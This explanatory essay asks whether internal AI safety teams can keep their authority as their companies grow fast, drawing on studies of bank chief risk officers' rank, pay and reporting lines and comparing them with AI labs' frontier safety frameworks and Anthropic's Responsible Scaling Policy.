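# Can internal AI safety teams keep their authority during rapid growth? The evidence from bank risk functions

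## What bank risk functions do, and which AI lab teams resemble them

The staff in a bank's risk function measure and limit the risks that the bank's business units take, but they don't run those units. Their head is usually the chief risk officer (CRO), an executive who oversees risk across the whole bank. Banks have long employed risk staff to restrain colleagues who profit from taking risks, and researchers have studied whether banks that gave these staff more standing later lost less money.

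Safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a job comparable to that of bank risk officers. They test new models for dangerous abilities and advise on safeguards and release, or in some cases decide on them. Like risk officers, they work for firms that earn their revenue from the activity the teams are meant to restrain. These companies are also growing very fast, so the banking record is useful mainly for judging whether such a team can keep its influence while its firm multiplies in size.

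### How banks earn money from risk

A bank borrows, mostly from depositors, and lends at a higher rate. Suppose it pays 3% on deposits and lends €20 million to a property developer for five years at 7%, with an arrangement fee of 1%. The loan brings in €200,000 at signing and €800,000 a year, before the bank's other costs. If the developer fails at the end of the third year and the half-empty building sells for €12 million, the bank has earned €2.6 million and lost €8 million. The bank would need a year's margin on ten such loans to cover that loss.

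If a bank pays bonuses on each year's revenue, the lender who arranged a bad loan can have three good years before anybody learns that it was bad, and may by then work elsewhere. Similarly, a trader who sells protection against a market crash collects a premium every month, and the position looks like steady profit until the crash comes. According to *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015), one of the main reasons controls inside banks have failed is that managements set pay by financial targets more than by control targets. The paper also raises, but does not settle, the question of how a bank should pay a trader who meets every control objective and brings in no revenue.

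The risk function estimates the loss on a loan in advance, based on how likely the borrower is to default and how much the bank would then recover. Its staff add the loan to others that could default in the same circumstances and compare the total with board-approved limits. The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, publishes international guidance on this work. Better Regulation's *Principle 6* (2015) sets out the Committee's sixth principle, under which the function also runs an early-warning system for breaches of the limits and should have the authority to oversee risk-taking across the whole bank.

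Much of the research on CROs concerns their stature, meaning their standing inside the firm. Outsiders can judge it by rank, pay, a seat on the top executive committee and access to the board. Stature is related to the reporting line, meaning the person or body who directs and appraises the officer and can dismiss them. A CRO may report to the chief executive, to the finance chief, or to the risk committee, the group of directors who oversee the firm's risks. According to the summary in the Financial Stability Institute's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), a CRO should have "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board", and the board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal. The principles require risk committees at banks whose failure would endanger the financial system and strongly recommend them at other banks.

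### One loan through the three lines

Most banks divide these duties using the three lines model. Business units are responsible for the risks they take, the risk function checks the units, and internal audit checks both. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) adopts the same division.

In the first line, a manager in the property lending unit gathers the developer's accounts, orders a valuation of the site and proposes the €20 million loan. The manager stays responsible for the loan as long as it runs. The rationale is that people who handle a transaction every day are best placed to notice problems with it.

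A credit officer in the risk function, the second line, earns nothing from the deal. She checks the valuation and recalculates the repayments on the assumption that a fifth of the offices stay empty. She also finds that the bank can lend only €15 million more before it reaches its limit on property lending. The manager can accept a smaller loan or ask the CRO for an exception. The smaller loan reduces the bank's first-year revenue from €1 million to €750,000. If the developer fails and the building sells for €12 million, it also reduces the bank's loss from €8 million to €3 million. The lower revenue reduces the manager's next bonus, while the bank benefits from the smaller loss some years later, if at all. After signing, the credit officer's colleagues monitor the rents and repayments and report to the risk committee.

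Internal audit is the third line. After the bank signs the loan, an auditor who had no part in it picks the file as part of a sample and checks whether the valuer was independent and whether the credit officer saw the papers before signing. The auditor has no say over the loan, but may criticize both the manager and the credit officer in a report to the board. Arndorfer and Minto would count the bank's external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line.

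The model owes much of its popularity to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, after which regulators began to recommend it. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, cites a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in which 96% of the financial institutions had adopted it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Before the crisis, the Swiss bank UBS built up large positions in American mortgage securities. By Arndorfer and Minto's account, general reports obscured the exposure, so top management never saw its true size. UBS's internal auditors found weaknesses at the trading desk responsible, but took months to complete their report. UBS had all three lines at the time, so having them is poor evidence that a bank controls its risks.

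### What counts as power

A better test is what the people in the boxes are able to do. Power, in the sense used throughout, consists of five things that can be observed:

- the right to stop or delay a decision, such as a loan, a trade or the release of an AI model
- access to information, including what the business units would rather keep to themselves
- access to the board without going through the chief executive
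- control of the function's own budget and staff
- protection from dismissal, for example a rule that only the board can remove the CRO

Each of them can exist formally but go unused. At the French bank Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel kept unauthorised positions for more than a year. Control staff had the right to question him and opened several inquiries into irregularities in his trades, but he lied to them and nobody pressed him hard enough. Arndorfer and Minto describe a similar gap in reporting lines, where most risk functions formally report to the board but are more likely to communicate day to day with senior management. Staff who work beside traders can come to see things as traders do. They also tend to have lower pay and less experience than the people they are supposed to challenge.

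A CRO who has not vetoed anything in three years may be weak, or may be so formidable that lenders no longer bring doubtful proposals. A veto count cannot distinguish between the two. Better evidence would be a record of proposals that were changed, shrunk or delayed because the risk function objected, together with a list of the exceptions that executives granted over those objections. Firms seldom publish either, which is one reason researchers use rank and pay instead.

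### Safety teams in AI companies

Safety teams in AI companies do three kinds of work. First, they evaluate models by testing whether they could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. Evaluators have to draw out a model's full ability, because a weak test makes the model seem safer than it is. Second, they build safeguards: filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of how customers use the model, and security against theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run it. Third, they advise on release by telling decision-makers what the tests found and whether the safeguards are good enough.

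AI companies set out the rules for this work in a frontier safety framework, a published document that states which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight.

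Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives these duties to a Responsible Scaling Officer. In the version that took effect in July 2026, the officer approves decisions to develop or release models on the basis of the company's risk assessments, reviews major contracts, oversees whether the work has enough resources, and receives staff reports of possible breaches. On paper, this covers much of the five signs of power. The policy is weak on protection from dismissal. It shields employees who report breaches from retaliation, but its governance section has no equivalent of the Basel rule that a board should approve the removal of a CRO.

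A company can also rewrite its framework. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Its board must approve any change to the policy. Companies are also losing some control over these frameworks, because lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have used them as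 a foundation for regulation.

The evaluators and the officers who rule on their findings are closest to a bank's second line, because they check a product that other people built. Engineers who write safeguards are nearer to the first line, because they build part of the product and its release may depend on their success. A team that does both jobs checks its own work. Schuett, who proposes that AI companies adopt the three lines model, found no public sign in 2023 that the AI research labs had done so.

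### What rapid growth means

For a bank, rapid growth means that its loans and total assets rise much faster than those of other banks over the same years. Total assets include securities and trading positions, so the measure also includes growth through trading desks.

Growth temporarily makes a bank look safer than it is. Suppose two banks make only three-year loans, and 4% of each year's lending goes bad, always in the third year. A bank that lends €100 million every year has €300 million outstanding, of which €4 million is bad, or 1.3%. A bank that doubles its lending each year, from €100 million to €200 million to €400 million, has €700 million outstanding and the same €4 million of bad loans, or 0.6%. The second bank's borrowers are no better, but its risk officers have to argue for caution just when the figures look most reassuring.

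AI labs have no loan book, but their growth can be measured by revenue, staff, computing power and the pace of releases. Anthropic is the clearest case of rapid growth. Its revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, which is still very fast.

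Staff numbers have risen less steeply, from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Headcount understates the change because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, now do much of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Human attention has become the bottleneck, since even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. That volume makes the job harder for a team that has to check what others produce.

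Nolan puts Anthropic's spending commitments at about $895 billion, most of it for computing and infrastructure. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that expected payments to one supplier, SpaceX, have risen from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic needs revenue to match these commitments, and new models bring in revenue. The pace of releases affects a safety team most directly, because every new model needs evaluation, and a team that does not grow has fewer days for each one when releases speed up.

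Researchers and practitioners give four different accounts of what keeps a risk or safety function powerful under such pressure:

- Formal rank gives officers power, so those with high pay, a seat on the top committee and a line to the board can restrain the business, a claim that researchers have tested with scores such as the Risk Management Index.
- A firm's settled appetite for risk determines both how much risk it takes and how strong a risk function it builds, so that the function's rank is a symptom of caution more than a cause of it.
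- Risk staff win influence through daily work inside the business, by making themselves useful early enough to shape decisions.
- Only outside compulsion, from supervisors, laws or courts, keeps such functions strong once restraint becomes expensive.

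## The case that rank and reporting lines give risk officers power

On this view, formal rank matters because nobody outside a bank is well placed to restrain it. Insured depositors have little reason to watch how the bank uses their money, and lenders to a very large bank may expect a government rescue. Shareholders can see a trading desk's profit, but they can't tell whether it came from skill or from risks that have not yet caused losses. Traders can also change a bank's position faster than supervisors can follow. Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (*Journal of Finance*, 2013) argues that the restraint may therefore have to come from a strong risk function inside the bank.

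Risk officers need the standing to challenge a decision as well as the ability to measure its risk. Suppose the head of mortgage trading wants to double a position and a risk officer objects. If the officer sits three levels below the trader, the chief executive may see the objection only as a line in someone else's summary, or not at all. If the officer sits on the same committee, earns comparable pay and can take the dispute to the directors, the trader has to win the argument. The reporting line matters because the chief executive may side with the trader. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2010) points out that chief executives want sales, assets and profits to grow, partly because growth raises their pay and prestige. If the chief executive also sets the chief risk officer's bonus, the officer has good reason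 to give way.

Bank supervisors reached a similar view from what they saw in the crisis. The Senior Supervisors Group, made up of agencies from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, held discussions with the largest financial institutions and reported in 2008. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010), the working-paper version of the later study, says the group concluded that the firms that came through well had strong, independent risk functions and a lively exchange between top management and the business units.

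If the view is right, then of two banks in similar businesses, the one whose risk officers have more standing should lose less in bad times. A bank that raises its risk officers' standing should also lose less than it did before.

### How Ellul and Yerramilli scored risk functions

Ellul and Yerramilli started from the 100 largest American bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) at the end of 2007 and kept the 72 with publicly traded shares. Those 72 held 78% of the assets of the American banking system. The researchers then read each company's annual reports and stock-exchange filings by hand, and gave it a score for every year from 1994 to 2009 in which it existed. They call the score the Risk Management Index (RMI). It has six components:

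- whether the bank has a CRO, or somebody with an equivalent title, who covers the whole company
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether that person is among the five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay as a ratio of the chief executive's pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often that year than the average across all the banks

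The pay ratio compares the CRO's pay with the chief executive's, as a sign of the CRO's power. At an invented bank, Harbour Bancorp, the chief executive receives $4 million in total. The CRO receives a salary of $500,000, a cash bonus of $700,000 and shares worth $800,000. Ellul and Yerramilli leave out the CRO's shares, because a CRO whose pay depends heavily on the share price may have less reason to restrain the traders. The ratio is therefore $1.2 million divided by $4 million, or 0.30, close to the sample average of 0.31.

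American companies have to disclose the pay of only their five highest-paid executives, so a CRO's pay may not be public. If Harbour's CRO is not among the five, and the fifth-highest earner receives $1 million, the researchers subtract one percentage point from that person's ratio of 0.25 and give Harbour 0.24. They do this even if the CRO earns $400,000 and the true ratio is 0.10. If Harbour has no CRO, they use the finance chief's pay where the bank discloses it. A finance chief on $1.6 million would give Harbour a ratio of 0.40, higher than the 0.30 it would get with a CRO on $1.2 million.

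CROs were among the top five in only about a fifth of the yearly observations, so the other four-fifths of the ratios were calculated from somebody else's pay. Ellul and Yerramilli reply that these rules make weak risk functions look stronger than they are, which should make any benefit of a strong one harder to detect. When they gave banks without a CRO a ratio of zero, their results became stronger. The ratio also changes with the chief executive's pay. If a bad year cuts that pay from $4 million to $3 million, the CRO's ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.40 even though the CRO's own pay and standing haven't changed.

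To turn six numbers into one score, the researchers used principal component analysis. The score is a weighted sum,

RMI = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆,

where the x's are the six components on a common scale. The method chooses the weights so that the sum captures as much as possible of the variation among banks. If banks that make their CRO an executive also tend to pay the CRO well, both components get large weights. A component that varies independently of the others gets a small one. This spares the researchers from having to judge which component matters most, but the weights then depend on what banks tend to do together, which may differ from what prevents losses. Ellul and Yerramilli recalculated the weights every year from that year's data, so that no score would draw on information from the future.

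The average score over the whole period was 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Just before the crisis, Wells Fargo had the highest score, 1.27, followed by JPMorgan Chase at 1.18. Citigroup, which later needed a government rescue, had 0.48. Corus Bankshares had the lowest, 0.14, and its bank failed in 2009. But Wachovia had an above-average score of 0.83, and by 2008 it was in such trouble that it agreed to be bought by Wells Fargo.

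The index covers only a small part of power as defined earlier. It does not measure whether a CRO can stop a trade, see what the traders see, control a budget or keep the job after a dispute with the chief executive. The two committee components relate to the board's attention to risk, but the main index does not include whom the CRO reports to.

### What the scores predicted

The study's main outcome is tail risk, the size of the losses on a bank's shares on their worst days. For each bank and year, the researchers averaged its share returns over the worst 5% of trading days, about twelve days a year. The average loss on such a day was 4.7%.

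A simple comparison shows almost no relationship between banks' scores and their tail risk the following year. One reason is that large banks tended to have both higher scores and higher tail risk. Banks with large derivatives desks and thin capital also tended to score higher, which suggests that some banks build strong risk functions because they plan to take more risk. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore used regressions to compare banks that were alike in size, profitability, funding, capital and loan quality.

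Across otherwise similar banks, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year, equivalent to cutting the average loss on a bad day from 4.7% to about 4.4%. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the influence of anything about the bank that stays the same, such as a cautious culture. In that comparison, a rise of one standard deviation was associated with 13.2% lower tail risk, or an average bad-day loss of about 4.1%.

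The within-bank figure matters more for the claim that rank gives power, but it describes an unusually large change. One standard deviation is slightly more than the whole rise in the average score between 1994 and 2009, from 0.48 to 0.73. Most banks' scores changed little over time compared with the differences between banks, so the estimate is based on limited variation. It is also much smaller than the estimate in the working paper, where a rise of one standard deviation in the score went with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk. The published estimate works out at about 0.19, for a longer period and a somewhat different measure of tail risk.

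Ellul and Yerramilli compared banks' average scores in 2005 and 2006 with their results during the financial crisis, in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher before the crisis went with 10.6% lower tail risk during it. High-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better stock returns. The difference in profits was 89% of the average, but that percentage is large because average profits were thin in those years. The researchers advise caution about the size of all these estimates, because a comparison at one point in time cannot account for lasting differences between banks.

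In ordinary years, high-scoring banks were more profitable but did not earn their shareholders better returns, so investors had no obvious reason to reward a strong risk function until the crisis. This matters for a fast-growing firm because its risk officers have to keep their standing through the good years.

The study also offers limited evidence about growth, because it controls for whether a bank's assets grew by more than 20% in a year. The researchers use this measure to identify large mergers, but it captures any growth of that size. In the year after such growth, banks scored about 0.04 lower than otherwise similar banks, roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. The difference was only weakly significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. So fast-growing banks had slightly weaker risk functions, but there is little sign that growth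 had weakened them. The study did not test whether a high score protects a fast-growing bank as well as a slow-growing one.

### Weak points and replies

The table lists the study's main estimates and their most important variations. Each coefficient is the change in tail risk for a one-point rise in the index, so a more negative number means more protection. A result is significant at the 5% level if, when no real relationship exists, a result at least that large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

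| Comparison | Coefficient | Standard error | Significant at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across banks, 1995–2010 | −0.009 | 0.004 | 5% |
| Within banks, 1995–2010 | −0.022 | 0.010 | 5% |
| Within banks, fixed index weights | −0.011 | 0.007 | not significant |
| Within banks, committee reporting line added | −0.010 | 0.007 | not significant |
| Across banks, instrumental variable, 2001–2010 | −0.021 | 0.012 | 10% |
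| Dynamic panel | −0.097 | 0.014 | 1% |
| Across banks, 2007–08 | −0.029 | 0.010 | 1% |
| Across banks, 2007–08, instrumental variable | −0.049 | 0.027 | 10% |

The evidence is weaker on mortgage securities, the assets at the centre of the crisis. In the abstract of their working paper, Ellul and Yerramilli list among their main findings that high-scoring banks held less of these securities and traded less in derivatives. When the published version adjusted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks, the estimate for mortgage securities shrank by three-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. The published estimate for derivatives is not significant either.

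This weakens the argument, because lower mortgage holdings would have shown that powerful risk officers protected their banks by keeping them out of the assets that later collapsed. Without that result, the study still links high scores to smaller losses but provides less evidence of what the officers did. The best reply is that high-scoring banks had a smaller proportion of bad loans during the crisis, a result that held up after the same adjustment for size. Risk functions check loans as part of their everyday work, so it is plausible that powerful risk officers reduced losses this way.

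The within-bank result also depends on how the researchers built the index. Its weights change annually, so a bank's score can change even when its risk function doesn't. If the weight on pay goes up, for example, a bank with a well-paid CRO rises relative to other banks. When Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) repeated the analysis with fixed weights in *Internet Appendix for "Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk"*, the within-bank estimate halved and was no longer statistically significant.

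It also lost its significance when they added a seventh component, which records whether the bank's main management-level risk committee reports directly to the board instead of to the chief executive. Because this component concerns a committee of managers, the result is only indirect evidence about CROs. Still, if reporting lines give risk staff power, the index should have predicted losses better with this component, and it did not.

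The comparisons across banks, however, stayed significant with both versions of the index. Two other methods that use changes over time, applied to the original index, gave estimates close to the original −0.022, although one was significant only at the 10% level. The paper's main text describes the results from the alternative indices as "qualitatively similar", which is fair for the comparisons across banks but generous for those within banks.

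To see which part of the index accounted for its results, Ellul and Yerramilli replaced it with two separate measures, the CRO's pay ratio and the quality of the board's risk oversight, based on the committee's experience and how often it met. Neither measure reproduced all the results. In the crisis, higher CRO pay went with higher profits, while better board oversight went with fewer bad loans, better stock returns and lower tail risk. Over the longer period, CRO pay was weakly related to tail risk across banks, and neither measure was significantly related to it within banks.

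The researchers conclude that the index captures aspects of strength that its parts miss. This is possible, since a well-paid CRO and an attentive committee may need each other. But the study does not show whether a bank or AI company that wanted to copy the high scorers should promote its risk officer or make its directors more attentive. The evidence from the crisis slightly favours more attentive directors.

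The Russian financial crisis of 1998 caused American banks heavy losses. Risk-function scores rose across the industry after 1999, but banks with above-median tail risk in 1998 did not raise theirs more than others did from 1998 to 2000, from 2000 to 2003 or from 2003 to 2006. Over the decade after the crisis, their scores were also lower than those of other banks of similar size. These findings are the hardest to reconcile with the view that banks choose their risk functions to suit the dangers they face, because the banks that suffered most should then have strengthened their functions most. The three shorter comparisons cover only 37 to 55 banks each, so they could miss a modest difference.

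Ellul and Yerramilli accept that this fits better with a settled business model, in which a bank's appetite for risk determines both its exposures and its risk function. The same explanation could account for banks doing badly in one crisis after another. A permanent appetite for risk cannot explain the within-bank result, because it compares each bank with itself. It therefore matters a great deal that this result depends on the choice of index.

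### Testing whether rank is the cause

Even a solid within-bank result could reflect a change in the bank's appetite for risk rather than the CRO's power. Suppose a bank has a narrow escape, and its frightened chief executive sells the riskiest positions and promotes the CRO in the same month. The bank's score rises and its losses fall, but the CRO has not yet restrained anybody. Ellul and Yerramilli used two methods to address this problem.

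The first method uses an instrumental variable, which is something that changes a bank's risk function for reasons unconnected with the bank's own appetite for risk. The researchers sorted banks into ten groups by size in 1998 and calculated, for each bank, how much the scores of the other banks in its group rose between 1998 and 2000. Banks whose peers' scores rose more tended to have higher scores themselves in later years. The researchers then used only the part of each bank's later score that its peers' rise could predict. Higher predicted scores went with lower tail risk, both in 2007–08 and over 2001–2010, although only at the 10% significance level.

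This makes it unlikely that the result comes from a bank's own change in attitude to risk, because a bank that became more cautious in 2005 could not have changed what its peers did in 1999. But the method works only if the peers' reforms affected a bank's tail risk solely through the bank's own risk function. Banks of similar size also share regulators, customers and lines of business, any of which could affect both the reforms and the later losses. Ellul and Yerramilli answer that the measure is not specific to any one bank, that at least three years separate the 1998 crisis from the losses they study, and that the crises of 1998 and 2007 had very different causes. These points are reasonable, but banks in the same size group have almost the same value on this measure, so the test comes close to comparing ten groups of banks and provides much less information than the number of banks suggests.

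The other method, a dynamic panel model, accounts for the possibility that past losses drive both the current risk function and current losses. The model includes each bank's tail risk in the two previous years. It is estimated on changes from year to year, which removes a bank's permanent traits. Data from three or more years earlier are used to predict the changes in the score, on the assumption that this year's shocks don't affect data that old.

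The estimate has the expected sign and is highly significant, but it is suspiciously large. Taken literally, a rise of one standard deviation in the score would reduce tail risk by 58%, more than four times the ordinary within-bank estimate. The model also passes its standard validity check with a p-value of 1.000. In models of this type, a value that high is a well-known warning that there are too many instruments for the check to detect a problem, though Ellul and Yerramilli treat it as reassuring. The method also cannot rule out that something new, such as a change of strategy, altered the risk function one year and the bank's losses the next.

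Ellul and Yerramilli believe that strong risk functions restrain risk-taking, and that changes in a bank's appetite for risk affect both the strength of its risk function and the risks it takes. They think these two effects are very hard to separate, but that changing appetites cannot explain the whole relationship. Their tests roughly support this modest conclusion. A cleaner test would need a change that the banks did not choose, such as a law requiring some of them to set up risk committees.

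### Whom the CRO reports to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied the reporting line directly. They compared how 372 American banks were organised in 2006 with the banks' stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Because they measured the banks' organisation before the crisis, crisis losses cannot have caused it.

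Having a CRO on the executive board made no visible difference to a bank's share performance in this study once the researchers allowed for size, capital and other characteristics. About one bank in eight had a CRO at that rank.

The reporting line did make a difference, though in a much smaller sample. Small banks seldom publish such details, so the researchers looked for reporting lines only among 86 mostly larger banks and found complete information for 85. They also checked 25 other banks chosen at random and found complete information for none. In seven of the 85 banks the CRO reported directly to the board, and in six to the chief executive. The other 72 either had a CRO who reported to somebody else or disclosed no reporting line for a CRO.

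On average, $100 of shares in one of the 85 banks in July 2007 was worth about $74 at the end of 2008. Other things being equal, the investment ended about $24 higher if the bank's CRO reported to the board and about $28 lower if the CRO reported to the chief executive, in each case compared with the 72 other banks. Profits relative to shareholders' equity followed the same pattern. The results also held when Aebi and colleagues controlled for each bank's share performance in the 1998 crisis, which is some evidence against the idea that the reporting line merely identifies banks that always do well in a crisis.

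These are very large differences to base on thirteen banks. The main regression has sixteen explanatory variables for 85 banks, so one or two banks' results could change the answer considerably. Aebi and colleagues also say they had no valid instrument for testing causation. A board that asks its CRO to report to it directly may already be more careful in other ways, and the study cannot separate the effect of that care from the effect of the reporting line.

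All six CROs who reported to the chief executive sat on their bank's executive board, as did five of the seven who reported to the board of directors. The banks whose CROs reported to the chief executive did worst, despite those officers' high rank. If that result is sound, high rank does not make up for depending on the chief executive. This fits the argument that the chief executive is often the person a CRO has to oppose, but it fits badly with an index that gives credit for executive rank and ignores the CRO's reporting line.

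Risk committees also show a difference between having a structure and using it. Among the 85 banks, having a dedicated risk committee was associated with worse returns, but each additional meeting was associated with better ones. By the study's estimates, a committee had to meet about seven times a year before its bank did better than a bank with no such committee, and the average committee met about four times. Ellul and Yerramilli's results on board oversight in the crisis are consistent with this, since frequent meetings raise a bank's score on their measure.

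Reporting to the board helps only if directors want to hear bad news, and other results from Aebi and colleagues suggest that many did not. Banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis and in some comparisons did worse, as did banks with large institutional shareholders. The researchers suggest that boards had pushed their banks to maximise shareholder returns, and so encouraged risks that looked profitable at the time.

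Some directors may also have lacked the knowledge to use what a CRO told them. Aebi and colleagues' 2010 draft cites a survey of 500 senior managers involved in risk management at leading banks, in which 45% thought their organisation lacked risk experience at board level. Appointing more bankers as directors may not solve this. In that draft's full sample of 372 banks, those with more directors from banking or insurance had lower returns in the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli, however, count financial experience on the risk committee as a strength in their index. The two may be compatible, since a former banker on the risk committee has a different job from one who helps set strategy, but neither study tests that.

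Aebi and colleagues recommend that the CRO and the chief executive be at the same level, and ideally that both report to the board. They add that this may reduce a bank's performance in normal times. A growing bank would have to accept that risk in the years when its competitors seemed to be doing well without this structure.

### Pay, mortgages and the sceptics

A third study, *Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, 2009), found that mortgages issued by lenders with relatively powerful risk managers had lower default rates, according to Ellul and Yerramilli's summary. It measured power as the risk manager's share of the total pay of the five highest-paid executives.

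Loan defaults are a better test of whether risk staff influenced the business than share prices on bad days, because defaults depend more directly on whom the bank chose to lend to. Share prices also reflect panic, rumours and the prospect of a rescue. But like the other findings, this one doesn't show that paying a risk manager well makes a lender cautious, since a lender that is already cautious may both pay its risk manager well and turn down weak borrowers. There is also some doubt about whose power the study measured, because Ellul and Yerramilli describe the measure elsewhere in their paper as one of the finance chief's power.

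Sceptics had already suggested that titles and pay might be mostly for show. A bank might appoint a risk manager to satisfy its supervisors while traders and top executives kept the real power. Or traders' bonuses might rise so steeply with their gains that no risk officer, however senior, could restrain them. Ellul and Yerramilli treat this as the main alternative to their own view. They cite David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, who tried to warn senior managers about subprime and other risky loans but could not stop the company from taking them on.

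Their results make it hard to believe that risk functions were only for show, because then scores based on rank and pay should not have predicted losses. Andrukonis's case still shows that an officer can identify the right danger and tell the right people without changing the decision. In the survey of 500 managers, 76% felt that banks still looked down on risk as a support function.

In 2008 and 2009, sceptics also pointed to Goldman Sachs, where the head of risk reported to the chief financial officer. According to Aebi and colleagues, most banks before the crisis had a head of risk who usually reported to the chief financial officer and had no influence on strategy. By their reasoning, Goldman's head of risk should have been in a weak position, yet the bank reduced its exposure to American mortgages earlier than most of its rivals. The same reporting line could therefore go with considerable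 influence at one bank and almost none at many others.

Goldman alone cannot disprove an average tendency, but this average is based on only thirteen banks, which makes it easier to doubt than most. In the larger study, Ellul and Yerramilli added Goldman and nine other financial firms to their sample and still found that higher scores went with lower tail risk. That does not settle the matter, because their scores do not record whom the CRO reports to. A plausible reading of the Goldman case is that a risk officer can get power from a superior who has it and is willing to use it. Such power can be effective while it lasts, but it depends on one person's backing, and a new finance chief could withdraw it without changing the organization chart.

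## The case that structure only reflects a firm's appetite for risk

If Goldman's head of risk had influence because more powerful people at the bank wanted caution, the same may be true of every influential risk officer. According to this business-model explanation, owners and chief executives choose how much risk the firm will take and build a risk function to match. Banks with senior CROs would then have smaller losses even if the CROs had no effect on them.

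The economist René Stulz's *Risk Management, Governance, Culture, and Risk Taking in Banks* gives the fullest version of the argument. A bank has to take some risk to do profitable business, but too much scares off depositors, trading partners and recruits. The level of risk that makes the bank worth most to its shareholders lies between these extremes, and it is seldom the safest one available. Borrowers with an A credit rating, two grades below the top, defaulted at an average rate of only 0.08% a year from 1981 to 2011. A bank that insisted on the top grade would give up many good deals for very little extra safety.

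Stulz imagines two banks. Bank Safe is worth most at a high credit rating, and the last bit of risk it takes to reach that point adds little value. Bank Risky is worth most at a lower rating and loses a lot of value if it takes too little risk. Both lose heavily if they take too much, so both have reason to pay for a good risk function, but at Bank Risky that function would help the bank stay risky. This could explain why Ellul and Yerramilli found higher risk-management scores at banks with large derivatives desks and thin capital.

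On this account, a good risk function catches risks that are bad for the bank's owners, such as a trader underpricing crash protection to earn a bonus. Otherwise it keeps the bank near the level of risk its owners chose, which may be dangerous for everybody else. Suppose a bank with €10 billion of shareholders' money considers a strategy with a 95% chance of earning €1 billion and a 5% chance of losing €30 billion. The owners can lose only their €10 billion, so on average they gain €450 million (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45). If we include the other €20 billion of losses, which would fall on lenders, the deposit insurer or taxpayers, the strategy loses €550 million on average (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55). A CRO who measured the risk perfectly and served the owners faithfully would therefore approve a strategy that loses money overall.

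Stulz uses this reasoning against the studies of CROs. If exceeding a risk target harms cautious banks more, they will invest more in risk management. Strong risk functions will then seem to reduce risk when they merely accompany a low target. He concludes that paying a CRO more relative to the chief executive will not by itself make a bank safe.

### Banks that did badly twice

If a bank's appetite for risk is stable, the same banks should do badly in different crises. In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) tested this against the alternative that a bank learns from a bad crisis and does better in the next. Executives said they had learned. In March 2008, six months before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, its chief executive said the firm had learned a great deal in 1998, when he was also in charge.

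The researchers followed 347 American banks, including some investment banks, that had listed shares in both 1998 and 2006. For each bank, they measured the fall in its share price from 3 August 1998, two weeks before Russia's default, to its lowest point that year. The average fall was 26%. They then compared each bank's fall with its share return from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's shares lost 31% a year.

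Each additional percentage point that a bank lost in 1998 predicted an additional loss of about 0.66 points a year in the later crisis, so a bank that had fallen by 36% instead of 26% would be expected to lose 6.6 points more a year. After adjustment for size, leverage (how much a bank relies on debt) and other traits, the 1998 return predicted later losses almost as well as leverage did. About 7.5% of the banks failed by the end of 2009, and a 1998 return one standard deviation worse went with a 5 percentage point higher probability of failure.

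Returns in an ordinary period in 1997 did not predict losses in 2007–08, and returns in the 1998 crisis did not predict returns in the calm of 2005 and 2006. The 1998 losses therefore seem to reflect something about a bank that matters mainly in a crisis. The chief executive's personality is probably not the explanation, because the link between losses in the two crises was no stronger at the 43% of banks that had the same chief executive both times.

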